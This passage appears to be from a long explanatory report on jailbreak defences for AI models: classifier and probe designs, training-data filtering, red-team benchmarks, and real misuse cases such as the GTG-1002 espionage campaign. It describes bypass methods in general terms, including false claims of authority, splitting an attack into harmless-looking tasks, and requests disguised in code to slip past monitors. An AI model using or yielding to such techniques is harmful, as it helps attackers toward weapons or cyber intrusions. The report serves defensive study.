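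Full parity would mean checking every exchange with a second model as large as the first, which might roughly double the compute needed for an answer. Cunningham and colleagues reduced the extra compute in two ways. They first arranged the classifiers in two stages, as Anthropic later did for cybersecurity on Fable 5.1. The first stage uses little compute and can raise many false alarms, since it only refers an exchange to the better classifier and doesn't refuse it. They then replaced the first-stage classifier with a probe on the main model's activations.

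A probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results to get a score for harm. The main model has already done most of the work of interpreting the text, so the probe adds almost no computation. For a mid-sized open model, the researchers calculate that a probe takes about 377,000 operations per token, while even a small separate classifier takes 8 billion. A probe also partly addresses the problem of parity. If the main model has decoded a disguised request, its activations may reflect the meaning even when the text does not.

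One difficulty in training the probe was that each training example has one label for the whole exchange, but the probe has to score every token. A harmless exchange and a harmful one may begin with the same words, and ordinary training would push the probe to rate that shared beginning as 50% likely to be harmful. The researchers therefore gave most weight to the places where the probe was most confident of harm, and averaged its scores over 16 tokens so that one odd word wouldn't trigger it. With these changes, the probe did almost as well against recorded attacks as a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's small models. The two also tended to make different mistakes, so combining them worked better than using either alone.

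In the finished system, the probe screens every exchange and sends about 5.5% of them to the Haiku classifier. The final score for those is a weighted sum:

*z* = 0.55 × *z*(probe) + 0.45 × *z*(classifier)

Cunningham and colleagues tested their systems on questions about weapons of mass destruction, and give these figures for the four designs they compared:

| Design | Computing cost (first design = 100) | High-risk bypasses found | Attempts | Share of real traffic refused |
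|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two stages, without a probe | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Two stages, with a probe | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The final system clearly uses less compute than the exchange classifier, about a fortieth as much, but the evidence that it is more robust is weaker. Red teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours and made 198,000 attempts on the final system. They found one high-risk bypass, after 30 hours of work, and it didn't get answers to all eight questions. The same number of attempts would have produced only one or two bypasses at the rate for the two-stage design without a probe, and three or four at the rate for the original design. One bypass is fewer than expected at either rate, but it is too few to show how much more robust the final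 system is.

Cunningham and colleagues compare their 0.05% refusal rate with the 0.38% that Sharma and colleagues reported, but their own version of the older design had a rate of just 0.073%, so much of the improvement came before the new methods. The 0.05%, like Anthropic's launch figure for Fable 5, also includes both justified and mistaken blocks. The rate could be much higher among scientists, and Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did.

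Experts may also succeed where paid volunteers fail. Nobody in the bounty programme found a technique that got full detail on every question from the two-stage design that had no probe. Experts outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for it, using automated tools and considerable effort.

### Claims that a conversation cannot prove

Better classifiers don't help with a request that is harmful only because of who sends it. A developer can weaken one kind of competing objective by training a model to give less weight to the words "for research", but honest researchers write those words too. A sender's nationality is just as hard to check. After the US government's order in June 2026, Anthropic had no reliable way to identify foreign nationals in real time, so it suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone.

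The defence is to check users' identity before the conversation starts, as Anthropic does for Mythos. O'Brien and colleagues suggest leaving dual-use knowledge out of the model and keeping it in a separate database that the model can consult only for trusted users. Anyone else who jailbroke the model would then get much less dual-use knowledge from it. Identity checks don't reveal an approved user's motives or whether a password was stolen, so the developer still needs classifiers and monitoring.

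### Retraining by whoever holds the weights

All the defences so far are designed for models that the developer runs. An open-weight model's weights (the numbers set by training) are public, so anyone can run it on their own computers. Such a user can leave out the classifiers and monitoring, and can also continue training the model on examples of their choosing until it no longer refuses. Even retraining with no harmful intent can weaken safeguards. Circuit breaking, a leading method for suppressing dangerous knowledge, quickly stopped working when O'Brien and colleagues retrained models on ordinary encyclopaedia text.

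The researchers therefore tried to keep the knowledge out from the start. They targeted biology topics that are fairly harmless but stand in for knowledge useful in making weapons. A first filter flagged documents containing at least two terms from a keyword list, and over 90% of the training data passed without further checks. A small classifier could then review the flagged documents and remove those that were about the target topics. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing needed for training. The researchers trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on filtered data and one on all the data, to compare them directly.

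The filtered models did as well as the unfiltered one on general tests and much worse on the target topics. They still hadn't caught up after the researchers trained them for 10,000 steps on up to 305 million tokens of the kind of material that had been filtered out. Their resistance to retraining was more than ten times that of earlier methods. Filtering works here because it leaves much less suppressed knowledge for an attacker to recover.

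Still, 10,000 steps of retraining is not much in absolute terms. It took about 17 hours on two specialised processors, and the researchers accept that anyone able to do a hundred steps could probably do thousands. They have more hope that the training material will be hard to get. The research data they used, including its tests, cost over $200,000 to create, and truly dangerous material should be harder to assemble. Nobody has measured how much of it an attacker would need.

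A model trained on filtered data can still use information supplied in its prompt. In tests, filtered models did well when the prompt included a passage containing the answer before the question. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood an attack that used both retraining and supplied passages. An attacker who must find the right passages himself gains less from the model because he could read them without it, though he might still benefit from having it explain them.

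Filtering training data has so far worked for facts in a narrow field. Other researchers who filtered out toxic text got models that were sometimes easier to attack, and O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works better on precise knowledge found in few documents than on general tendencies. If so, it will probably be less effective in cybersecurity, because finding a flaw takes the same understanding of code as writing a program, and a developer can't remove that understanding from a model meant for programmers. Even in biology, the stricter filter discarded more than 8% of the training documents, including some that would be useful to a virology student. The experiments also used small models and multiple-choice questions, so they don't show how well filtering would work on a frontier model.

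### Whether perfect resistance is possible

Anthropic said in June 2026 that it suspected perfect resistance to jailbreaks was "not currently possible for any model provider". By the end of the month it went further and called full robustness probably impossible for any AI model, without limiting the claim to the present. Anthropic had an interest in saying this because it was defending Fable 5 against a government order over a reported jailbreak, and the order looks harsher if every rival has the same weakness. But researchers had said similar things before the order. O'Brien and colleagues, most of whom worked at the non-profit EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute or Oxford, wrote in 2025 that classifiers were unlikely to stop every attack. In 2023 Wei and colleagues thought that jailbreaks might be inherent in the way developers trained models for safety.

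The evidence that safeguards can be bypassed comes mainly from experience. Anthropic says that every safeguard in use in the industry is open to at least narrow jailbreaks, and determined attackers had some success against all of the best-tested systems described above. There is also reason to expect this to continue, since no test can cover everything a user might type, and a rule based on text can't distinguish between two people who send the same words. This doesn't prove that a robust model is impossible. It also applies only to models that people would want to use, since one that refused every request would be perfectly safe. Red teamers still extracted some harmful information from the 2025 prototype, even though it refused 44% of traffic.

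Anthropic's stated aim is to keep jailbreaks narrow or make them very hard to find, and to catch the ones that succeed. Software companies have long worked similarly. They assume that a large program contains undiscovered flaws, pay outsiders to report them and fix the worst ones first. Anthropic has borrowed much of this, including a programme on HackerOne, a platform companies use to collect reports of security flaws. Sometimes a bypass is itself a software flaw. One apparent universal jailbreak of the 2025 prototype depended on a programming error that let up to 128 tokens through after the classifier had flagged the answer.

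The comparison with software flaws is weaker for repairs. A programmer can often find the faulty lines of code, correct them and check that the flaw is gone. A jailbreak usually can't be traced to particular lines, because it depends on tendencies spread across millions or billions of learned numbers. The classifier that Anthropic added to Fable 5 in July blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but it also produced more false positives. Most software patches fix the flaw completely without stopping legitimate users from working. A software company can also usually specify what an intruder must not be able to do, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI don't fully agree on which tasks a model should refuse.

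A developer that runs its own model can replace a classifier for all its users at once, whereas a software patch protects only the customers who install it. The developer of an open-weight model cannot do this, because it has no way to update or recall the copies that people have already downloaded.

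## How well safeguards hold in tests and in real misuse

If every safeguard fails sometimes, its practical value depends on how often it fails and how much work an attacker must do to bypass it. Most published measurements come from developers testing their own models, but several outside groups now run their own tests comparing models from different companies.

### FAR.AI's comparison of four models

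*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) describes FAR.AI's July 2026 tests of flagship models from four developers: Claude Fable 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.5 from SpaceXAI (formerly xAI). The researchers collected 67 jailbreak components, mostly adapted from research papers, public code and online forums. These can be combined in more than 100 million ways, so the researchers drew 1,000 combinations at random, and an experienced red teamer put together another 500 by hand.

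They tried these combinations on 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological/nuclear, explosives, and cyber. Half were technical requests with little legitimate use however they are worded, and half stated a harmful aim openly. Running every combination on every request was impractical, so the researchers screened them first. A combination had to work on at least half of eight requests in a domain, then at least half of another 24. The researchers ran those that passed both rounds on all 72 requests, and counted a combination as a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least 54 (75%).

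Software graded the answers for compliance, relevance and harmful content. Team members labelled 600 answers by hand and found that the software had counted 2.3% of failed attempts as successes and missed 23.6% of real successes. A few false successes could hardly explain a combination's 54 successes out of 72, so the published counts are more likely too low than too high.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks in 1,000 random combinations | In 500 expert combinations | Average cost of finding one at random |
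|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000, if one exists |

Expertise made a large difference on the two weaker models. About 6% of the random combinations were universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5, compared with 77% of the expert's. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the shares were about 2% and 46%. The expert seems to have exploited the same weaknesses more efficiently, since the expert's combinations did well in almost exactly the same domains as the random ones.

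In biology, however, the random search found no universal jailbreak for any of the four models. When the researchers sent the technical biology requests without a jailbreak, Google's service blocked 97% of them before the model produced anything, and SpaceXAI's blocked 81%. Neither service blocked any of the cyber requests at that stage. Both companies had apparently concentrated their outer defences on biology, and those defences helped. Ten of the expert's combinations were universal biology jailbreaks for Grok 4.3, but none were for the newer Grok 4.5. In the other four domains, Grok 4.5 did no better than Grok 4.3, or did worse.

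### What the dollar figure measures

To get the $58, Timm and colleagues divided the money they had spent testing Grok 4.5 by the number of universal jailbreaks they found. Multiplying the cost per jailbreak by the number found gives a total of about $3,700 for Grok and $5,000 for Gemini. These totals cover the developers' charges for using the models, but not the attacker's time or the work of building FAR.AI's toolkit, which Timm and colleagues assume the attacker already has. FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), cautions that the cost per jailbreak measures how hard an attack is to find and is not a market price.

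An average over 63 jailbreaks is also an odd measure of cost for an attacker who needs only one. The researchers therefore made a second estimate, for an attacker who screens combinations cheaply, stops at the first reliable one, and gains little from near-duplicates. On this estimate, a universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 costs between $102 and $206 in the four domains where the random search found any. Both methods rank the models in the same order, but the order of the domains changes. Cyber was Grok's cheapest domain to jailbreak by the simple average, at $24, but the most expensive of the four by the second estimate. The ranking of models is therefore much more reliable than any single price.

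The $14,000 for Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol is a lower bound. Suppose that three combinations in every thousand really were universal jailbreaks. A random sample of 1,000 would still contain none of them about 5% of the time:

(1 − 0.003)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

Finding no working jailbreaks in 1,000 combinations gives 95% confidence only that the true share of combinations that work is below about 0.3%. Among 100 million combinations, 0.3% would be 300,000 working jailbreaks. Timm and colleagues used this reasoning to derive a minimum cost from finding no jailbreaks.

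That minimum applies only to the kinds of attack the researchers tried. They fixed every combination in advance, although some included a scripted follow-up message. They left out methods that keep adjusting the attack to the model's answers until it works, because these cost too much to run at scale. They say such methods can be particularly effective against the best-defended models. In August 2026 AI Frontiers reported that a universal jailbreak had obtained help with cyberattacks from GPT-5.6 Sol. Adam Gleave, who co-wrote the article, heads FAR.AI and worked on the leaderboard. The report doesn't contradict FAR.AI's result, but it shows why failing to find a jailbreak doesn't mean that none exists.

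### The chance that one attempt succeeds

Developers have replaced several of the models FAR.AI tested. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, includes models released in November 2026. Two of its benchmarks cover jailbreaks that seek help with chemical and biological weapons, using both single messages and longer conversations. They give the chance that a single attempt succeeds against each of 54 models. Gray Swan keeps the test items private so that developers can't train on them.

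In early December, attempts to bypass the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded 1.4% of the time for chemical weapons and 2.9% for biological ones. For Google's Gemini 4 Neon, the rates were 5.7% and 6.2%. These percentages aren't comparable with FAR.AI's counts of universal jailbreaks, because one attempt in seventy can still succeed against a model with no known universal jailbreak.

A low rate per attempt can still add up. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is:

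1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If each attempt has a 1.4% chance of success, at least one of 100 attempts would succeed about 76% of the time. The table applies the formula to three of the November models, using Gray Swan's rates for chemical weapons.

| Model | One attempt | Ten attempts | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 13% | 76% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 21% | 90% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 44% | 99.7% |

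Real attempts are not independent, though. In an extreme case, 1.4% of attacks would always work on a model and the rest never would. Someone who repeated one attack 100 times would still have only a 1.4% chance of success, while someone who tried 100 different attacks would have about the 76% chance shown in the table. Simple repetition does achieve little in practice. Timm and colleagues sent each of their 360 requests ten times without any jailbreak. Grok 4.5 gave a harmful answer at least once to 15 of the requests, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol to one each, and Fable 5 to none.

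Results from a Gray Swan contest in November also suggest that success depends heavily on who is trying. About 4,500 people sent 5.7 million messages to 26 models, and 2.8% of the messages produced a break. Only 1,179 people, roughly a quarter, succeeded, and they averaged 133 breaks each. If everyone had sent the average number of messages, well over a thousand, and each message had the same independent chance of working, practically everyone would have succeeded. Many of the others may have given up after a few messages, but it looks as though people who found a good technique kept using it.

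The formula may therefore underestimate a skilled attacker's chance of success, because he learns from each failure. The tracker also found that safeguards against chemical and biological misuse weaken under sustained pressure, according to the news site iAfrica.

Monitoring works in the other direction, since every failed attempt gives the developer a chance to notice the attacker and close his account. Suppose that one failure in twenty leads to a closure. At 1.4% per attempt, the chance that he succeeds before losing the account is:

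0.014 ÷ (1 − 0.986 × 0.95) ≈ 22%

With five accounts and the same odds on each, his chance would rise to about 71%. Closing accounts therefore works much better when new ones are hard to open. The closure rate here is invented, and a benchmark that tests only the model's answers cannot measure the real one.

### How long experts need

The UK government's AI Security Institute measures how well safeguards resist attack by the time its own experts need to find a universal jailbreak. Xander Davies, who leads the institute's red team, uses that term for a technique that gives consistent help throughout a harmful process requiring many exchanges with a model. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, found that the expert effort needed differed by a factor of 40 between two models released six months apart. In his talk *State of Jailbreaks* (2025), Davies said that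 the time for some models rose from ten minutes to seven hours over six months.

Safeguards have improved, but unevenly. Davies's team broke every system it tested. He found that getting help with biological misuse took about five hours, while getting other harmful content took ten minutes. He also found that capability scores accounted for only about 10% of the variation in models' resistance to jailbreaks, and he credits the improvement to engineering work on safeguards. FAR.AI's results fit this view, because Grok 4.5 became harder to jailbreak in biology but not in general.

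More recent figures are scarce. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a New York Times article from May, reports that Davies's team had recently needed about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest chatbot. The earlier talk gave a figure of seven hours, but for a different field and probably a different model, so the two figures don't establish a trend. The team also used an algorithm to send thousands of prompts to another system, which the newspaper agreed not to name, and that system eventually gave instructions for making a lethal mixture at home.

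Six or seven hours of expert work would probably put off someone acting on impulse, but it is a small obstacle for an intelligence service or an organised criminal group, which could reuse the bypass until the developer noticed. Someone without the experts' experience might need far longer or never succeed.

Tests before release sometimes find that a whole layer of safeguards is missing. In SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), versions with the full safeguards refused every request for help with evading screening, a task relevant to biological misuse. But when OpenAI switched off the separate biological classifiers on an early version, the model itself rarely refused. SecureBio would have missed this fault if it had tested only the complete system. The testers received access on 26 October and reported preliminary findings four days later. OpenAI then supplied an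 updated version that refused every request on the task, and released the model on 17 November.

### Investigators posing as ordinary users

In spring 2026, auditors at the US Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, posed as ordinary users of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok and tried to plan terrorist attacks, roughly as an amateur might. They got past the safeguards on all four in under twelve hours, according to Cybernews' *Government investigators got four AI chatbots to plan terror attacks in hours*. Two of the chatbots produced plans for a bomb, and a bomb squad commander confirmed that the bomb would detonate. The other two produced plans, with some errors, for damaging the electrical grid.

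FAR.AI found nothing on the Claude and GPT models it tested, including the older Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, but it used fixed attacks and required them to succeed on three quarters of the requests in a domain. The auditors needed only one plan from each chatbot and could adjust their questions as they went, so a model can pass FAR.AI's test and still fail theirs. Digital Trends' *Experts find it’s easy to manipulate AI chatbots*, citing a Wall Street Journal investigation, reports that researchers at the technology company Cisco also relied on conversation, steering ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini past their restrictions within five turns.

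### The espionage campaign of 2025

*Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, which Anthropic published in November 2025, describes the best-known case of a bypass outside a test. A group that Anthropic calls GTG-1002 used Claude Code, the company's programming tool, against about thirty organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies, and broke into a small number of them. Anthropic judged with high confidence that the Chinese state sponsored the group.

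According to Anthropic, people chose the targets and made a few important decisions in each operation, while the model did 80 to 90% of the work. It surveyed networks, looked for flaws, wrote code to exploit them, collected passwords and sorted the stolen data. The operators had told the model that it worked for a legitimate security company doing defensive tests, and had divided the attack into small tasks that looked harmless separately. Both deceptions exploited known limits of text-based safeguards.

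The model's output also contained errors, including passwords that didn't work and publicly available information presented as secret discoveries. The operators therefore had to check its results, which Anthropic described as an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. Anthropic's monitoring detected the campaign in mid-September, too late to prevent the successful intrusions. Anthropic then closed the accounts and notified affected organisations during an investigation of about ten days.

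Outside experts doubted how much the model had done. Dan Tentler of the security company Phobos Group told Ars Technica that he refused to believe attackers could get models to do things that nobody else could. Others complained that Anthropic had not released the technical traces defenders would need to check its account and look for the same intruders. The group had also relied mostly on freely available hacking tools.

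These objections apply mainly to the claim that the model did 80 to 90% of the work. That figure is based on Anthropic's own records, and there is no standard way to measure shares of the work in an intrusion. A model that runs thousands of routine scans could do most of the work by one count while people made every important decision. The objections are weaker against the basic claim that someone misused the model by claiming false authority and splitting the work into small tasks, since testers have repeatedly shown that both methods can work.

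### Misuse reported in 2026

The clearest reports from 2026 concern individuals and armed groups. The Wall Street Journal investigated conversations in which hundreds of people had asked ChatGPT about poisons and biological weapons since summer 2025. According to The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes*, the Journal found that some users received step-by-step guides that OpenAI employees thought even high-school biology students could follow. Digital Trends adds that experts in biology and terrorism examined some of the conversations and judged some of the information dangerously accurate. OpenAI suspended the accounts involved but didn't report any incidents to the authorities, and the law didn't require it to.

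This case is stronger evidence than the espionage campaign in one respect, because people outside the company examined what the model had written. The users' intent is less clear. Some may have been curious or writing fiction, and the reports don't show that anyone tried to make a weapon. They also don't show how many users needed a jailbreak. When the model answered without one, the safeguard had missed an undisguised harmful request.

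According to AI Frontiers, the militant group Boko Haram has trained members in jailbreaking so that they could fix weapons, design explosive devices and plan attacks. Some former members said the group would be willing to use chemical or biological weapons. Timm and colleagues cite a 2026 University of Cambridge report by Antonia Juelich on the group's use of AI. The training suggests that safeguards hindered the group, since its members would otherwise have had no reason to learn to bypass them. It also suggests that jailbreaking can be taught, so the hours an expert needs to find a technique may be a poor guide to how long others need to copy it.

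### From a harmful answer to a completed attack

Tests of safeguards measure whether a model gives a harmful answer. For that answer to cause harm, it also has to be correct, and the person who receives it needs the materials, skill and will to use it, and nobody must stop them. *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* (Turner, 2026) examines how far evaluations of this kind are from estimating real-world risk.

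Most tests don't establish whether the answers are correct. Timm and colleagues required answers to be specific and relevant, but didn't check their accuracy or whether they would improve an attacker's chances. The US auditors went further by consulting the bomb squad commander. Even there, the plan depended on someone buying the materials and assembling the device. Kevin Walsh, who directs the office's information technology audits, told Cybernews that a chatbot can't buy the materials for the user.

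A bypass can lead more directly to an attack in cybersecurity than in other fields, because a model connected to the right tools can carry out the steps itself. Walsh also said that agents in cybersecurity are already "doing the thing". But a bypass doesn't guarantee a successful attack. GTG-1002 got a model to do what it asked and still failed to get into most of the organisations it targeted.

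## Why a bypass matters more as models improve

The model that GTG-1002 deceived made mistakes, so people had to check its work. A more capable model would probably have made fewer, and the same deception might then have led to more break-ins. The general argument has four premises:

1. The harm that a bypass adds depends on what the bypassed model can do beyond the baseline, meaning what the attacker could already do with widely available tools and models.
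2. Dangerous capability rises with general capability.
3. A bypass costs a stronger model less of its ability than it costs a weaker one.
4. Safeguards and defenders do not improve fast enough to cancel this growth.

If all of these are true, a successful bypass will do more harm with next year's models than with this year's. There is strong evidence that dangerous capability is rising. Whether safeguards and defenders can keep up is much less certain, and may differ between cybersecurity and biology.

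### What a bypass adds

Uplift, or capability gain, is how much further a model takes a malicious user than his other tools would. For a model that someone has bypassed, a simple formula gives the gain *G*:

*G* = (1 − *t*) × *C* − *B*

*C* is what the model can do without safeguards. The jailbreak tax, *t*, is the share of that ability the model loses when jailbroken. *B* now stands for the baseline, which is what the attacker can do with the tools he already has, not the benefit of helping an honest user. All scores must use the same scale, such as the percentage of a set of harmful tasks completed. If *G* is negative, the bypass adds nothing because the attacker would do better with his existing tools.

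Suppose an older model scores 60 and a newer one 90. These scores are invented, but researchers have measured jailbreak taxes of 33.1% on a weaker model and 7.7% on a stronger one. The capability left after a bypass would then be:

- older model: 0.669 × 60 ≈ 40
- newer model: 0.923 × 90 ≈ 83

If the attacker's other tools would score 35, the bypass adds about 5 points on the older model and 48 on the newer one. The gain grows about ninefold while usable capability only doubles, because most of what the older model offered was available elsewhere. The lower tax explains only part of the increase. If the newer model also lost 33.1%, it would still keep 60 points, and the gain would be 25.

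Without a model, a novice can do little, but a trained intruder can already do much of what the model offers. The Frontier Model Forum observes that developers' safety frameworks mostly cover attackers with little skill. They generally set no thresholds for highly skilled groups, which may gain less from a model but could do the most damage with it.

### Evidence that dangerous capability is rising

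The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) built a simulated company network called The Last Ones. An attacker must complete 32 steps, from surveying the network to taking it over, and AISI estimates that this would take a human expert 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that in April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, became the first to complete all 32 steps. It did so in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6 from February, averaged 16.

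A month later, a newer version of Mythos Preview completed the first simulated network in six of ten attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did so in three, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. With so few attempts, Mythos Preview's rise from three to six could be luck. But the newer version also completed a second simulated network, which no model had done before, in three of ten attempts.

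These networks are easier targets than most real ones because they have no staff watching for intruders and a model isn't penalized for setting off an alarm. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems once it had access to the network.

AISI also has a set of shorter cyber tasks, which it ranks by how long they take a human expert. In February, it estimated that the length of task the best models complete 80% of the time had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. AISI calculates a doubling time of 4.2 months for general software tasks, using results from METR, a research non-profit. The similar rates are consistent with hacking skill growing along with programming skill. Filtering the training data can weaken the link between dangerous and general skills for some topics in biology, but nobody has shown how to do this in cybersecurity.

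Developers track dangerous capabilities with thresholds, each describing something a model might be able to do. A model that reaches a threshold needs further assessment or stronger safeguards. OpenAI's framework has a High and a Critical level for cybersecurity. OpenAI first treated a model as High in February, as a precaution and without definitive evidence, according to its *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* (2026). In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra had reached Critical. On 1 September it concluded that Astra had reached that level.

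A model is Critical if, without human help, it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a broad goal. In expert-led tests, OpenAI found that Astra could use unknown flaws to break out of a hardened browser and to gain full control of a hardened operating system. These targets were much harder than AISI's simulated networks, though again nobody was defending them at the time. The two designations came less than seven months apart, but that interval is a rough measure of progress because the company set the levels itself and applied the lower one before it was sure.

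Anthropic reported in August that Fable 5 could outperform experts on some highly complex biology tasks and give operational support on others. It concluded that the model could provide "significant uplift" to a malicious actor, but published no figure with that conclusion.

Companies base these thresholds on different parts of the formula. According to the Frontier Model Forum, Amazon's cyber threshold counts only uplift beyond publicly available research and tools, which is roughly *C* − *B*. OpenAI's Critical level describes *C* alone, so a model could remain Critical even after freely available models had caught up with it, when a bypass would add very little. Several companies also require the uplift to be "significant" or "material", and the Forum concedes that developers have to judge for themselves what that means.

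### What a jailbreak costs the model

In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), all at Anthropic, measured the jailbreak tax on the company's models. They took 28 jailbreaks from Anthropic's bug bounty, expert red teams and published papers, and applied each to five sets of harmless multiple-choice questions, mostly about biology. An attacker would adjust the wording to get the best results, so they tried ten ways of asking and kept the highest score for each jailbreak.

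Averaging their published scores over the five sets gives:

| Model | Score without a jailbreak | Average score with a jailbreak | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 61.2% | 40.8% | 33.1% |
| Sonnet 4 | 67.9% | 51.9% | 24.3% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 70.2% | 57.3% | 18.6% |
| Opus 4.5 | 77.6% | 68.4% | 11.8% |
| Opus 4.6 | 77.8% | 68.8% | 11.4% |
| Opus 4.6, maximum thinking effort | 83.6% | 76.5% | 7.7% |

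The last two rows show the same model with different amounts of thinking, so an attacker can reduce the performance lost to a jailbreak just by letting the model think for longer. Even with a jailbreak, Opus 4.6 at maximum effort scored higher on every set than Sonnet 4.5 did without one.

The main reason seems to be that 19 of the 28 jailbreaks disguise the request in some kind of code. A weaker model has trouble reading the disguise, so it often answers the wrong question or answers badly. In the transcripts that Zhu and colleagues examined for one set, successful decoding correlated strongly with correct answers (*r* = 0.79). So a model that is better at reading disguised requests also gives the attacker better answers.

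Multiple-choice scores are an imperfect measure of this loss, partly because a model can guess. On GPQA Diamond, which has four options per question, guessing scores about 25%. Haiku 4.5 fell from 64.6% to 39.1%, so it lost almost two thirds of its advantage over guessing. Opus 4.6 at maximum effort fell from 92.4% to 87.3% and lost less than a tenth of its advantage. The difference between the models is therefore probably larger than it appears in the table.

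The low tax is also less alarming because jailbreaks did more damage on questions that required reasoning than on those that mainly required recall. On a set of questions about planning DNA cloning, even Opus 4.6 at maximum effort lost about a quarter of its score, dropping from 97.0% to 73.2%. Planning real laboratory work would require a good deal of this kind of reasoning.

The loss was larger still when the model worked as an agent, carrying out a long task with tools. In a preliminary test, Zhu and colleagues applied nine of the jailbreaks to a version of Opus 4.6 without refusal training and gave it 30 open-ended biology tasks. It lost 40% of its score on average, compared with 8 to 15% on the question sets. The loss ranged from under 2% for one jailbreak to about 76% for another. The researchers had tried to keep the agent working in code so that a monitor wouldn't notice, but it often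 lapsed into plain text, and a real monitor might have stopped it then. A more skilled attacker, though, might have found a method that lowered the score less. In the invented example, a 40% loss would cut the newer model from 90 to 54.

Most of the 28 jailbreaks also fail against Anthropic's current classifiers, and a low jailbreak tax doesn't help an attacker whose request never reaches the model. One automated attack, however, got 92 to 100% of 25 harmful biology prompts past the latest classifier and lowered the models' scores by less than 5%. Zhu and colleagues also found that versions of this attack that were better at evading the classifier didn't lower scores any further. They advise developers not to count on the jailbreak tax when arguing that a model is safe to release. This is sensible even if the tax is usually high, since an attacker can choose the jailbreak that degrades the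 model least.

### When the baseline rises too

In the invented example, the baseline stayed at 35 while the best model went from 60 to 90. In reality, widely available models improve too. If the baseline rose as fast as the frontier, capability growth alone would not increase what an attacker gains from a bypass.

Open-weight models matter most here because their users can remove the safeguards. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed models by four months on average since January. In cybersecurity, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the lag at four to seven months in July for two leading models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives six to seven months for the newer GLM-5.3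 in October. The two organisations use different tests, so the October figure doesn't show that the gap has widened again.

The formula shows how much this matters. Suppose the attacker's best alternative is an open-weight model that scores *D* points below the closed one, so that *B* = *C* − *D*. Then:

*G* = (1 − *t*) × *C* − (*C* − *D*) = *D* − *t* × *C*

The gain is now the gap between the two models minus the points lost to the jailbreak. In the example, the gap was originally 60 − 35 = 25 points and the jailbreak lowered the score by about 20, which left a gain of about 5. Suppose the open-weight model then improves faster than the closed one, and they reach 70 and 90. The gap narrows to 20 points, but the jailbreak now lowers the score by only 7, so the gain rises to 13.

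The argument thus depends much more on the jailbreak tax as the baseline rises. If the tax had stayed at 33.1%, the jailbreak would have lowered the model's score by 30 points. That is more than its lead over the open-weight model, so the attacker would have done better with the open-weight model. The same is true at the 40% loss from the test on agents. The argument is therefore weakest where an attacker needs an agent to do long, disguised tasks, and stronger where he needs only good answers.

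Someone who finds a closed model too hard to bypass can easily switch to an open-weight one. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused AISI's cyber tasks, but the testers got past the refusals by trying again. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, helped with exploit development and offensive operations without resistance. Switching can also save money. AISI estimates that a full-length run on its simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2, which got about as far, and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, which got less far.

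Even a perfect safeguard denies an attacker only the gap *D*, because he can switch to another model for the rest. But the gap is still large at the frontier. CAISI, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model in cybersecurity at its release, and still significantly weaker than the strongest closed US models. In July, UK AISI and CAISI reached a similar conclusion about Kimi K3 (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). In 2025, the group GTG-1002 deceived Claude Code even though open-weight models were available, which suggests that it thought the more capable model was worth the effort.

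A lag of a few months also matters more when progress is fast. If task lengths double every 4.7 months, a model four months ahead can handle tasks about 1.8 times as long, and a model seven months ahead tasks about 2.8 times as long. A bypass is therefore most valuable soon after a model's release and loses value as open-weight models catch up. The next closed model then opens the gap again.

### A laboratory trial with novices

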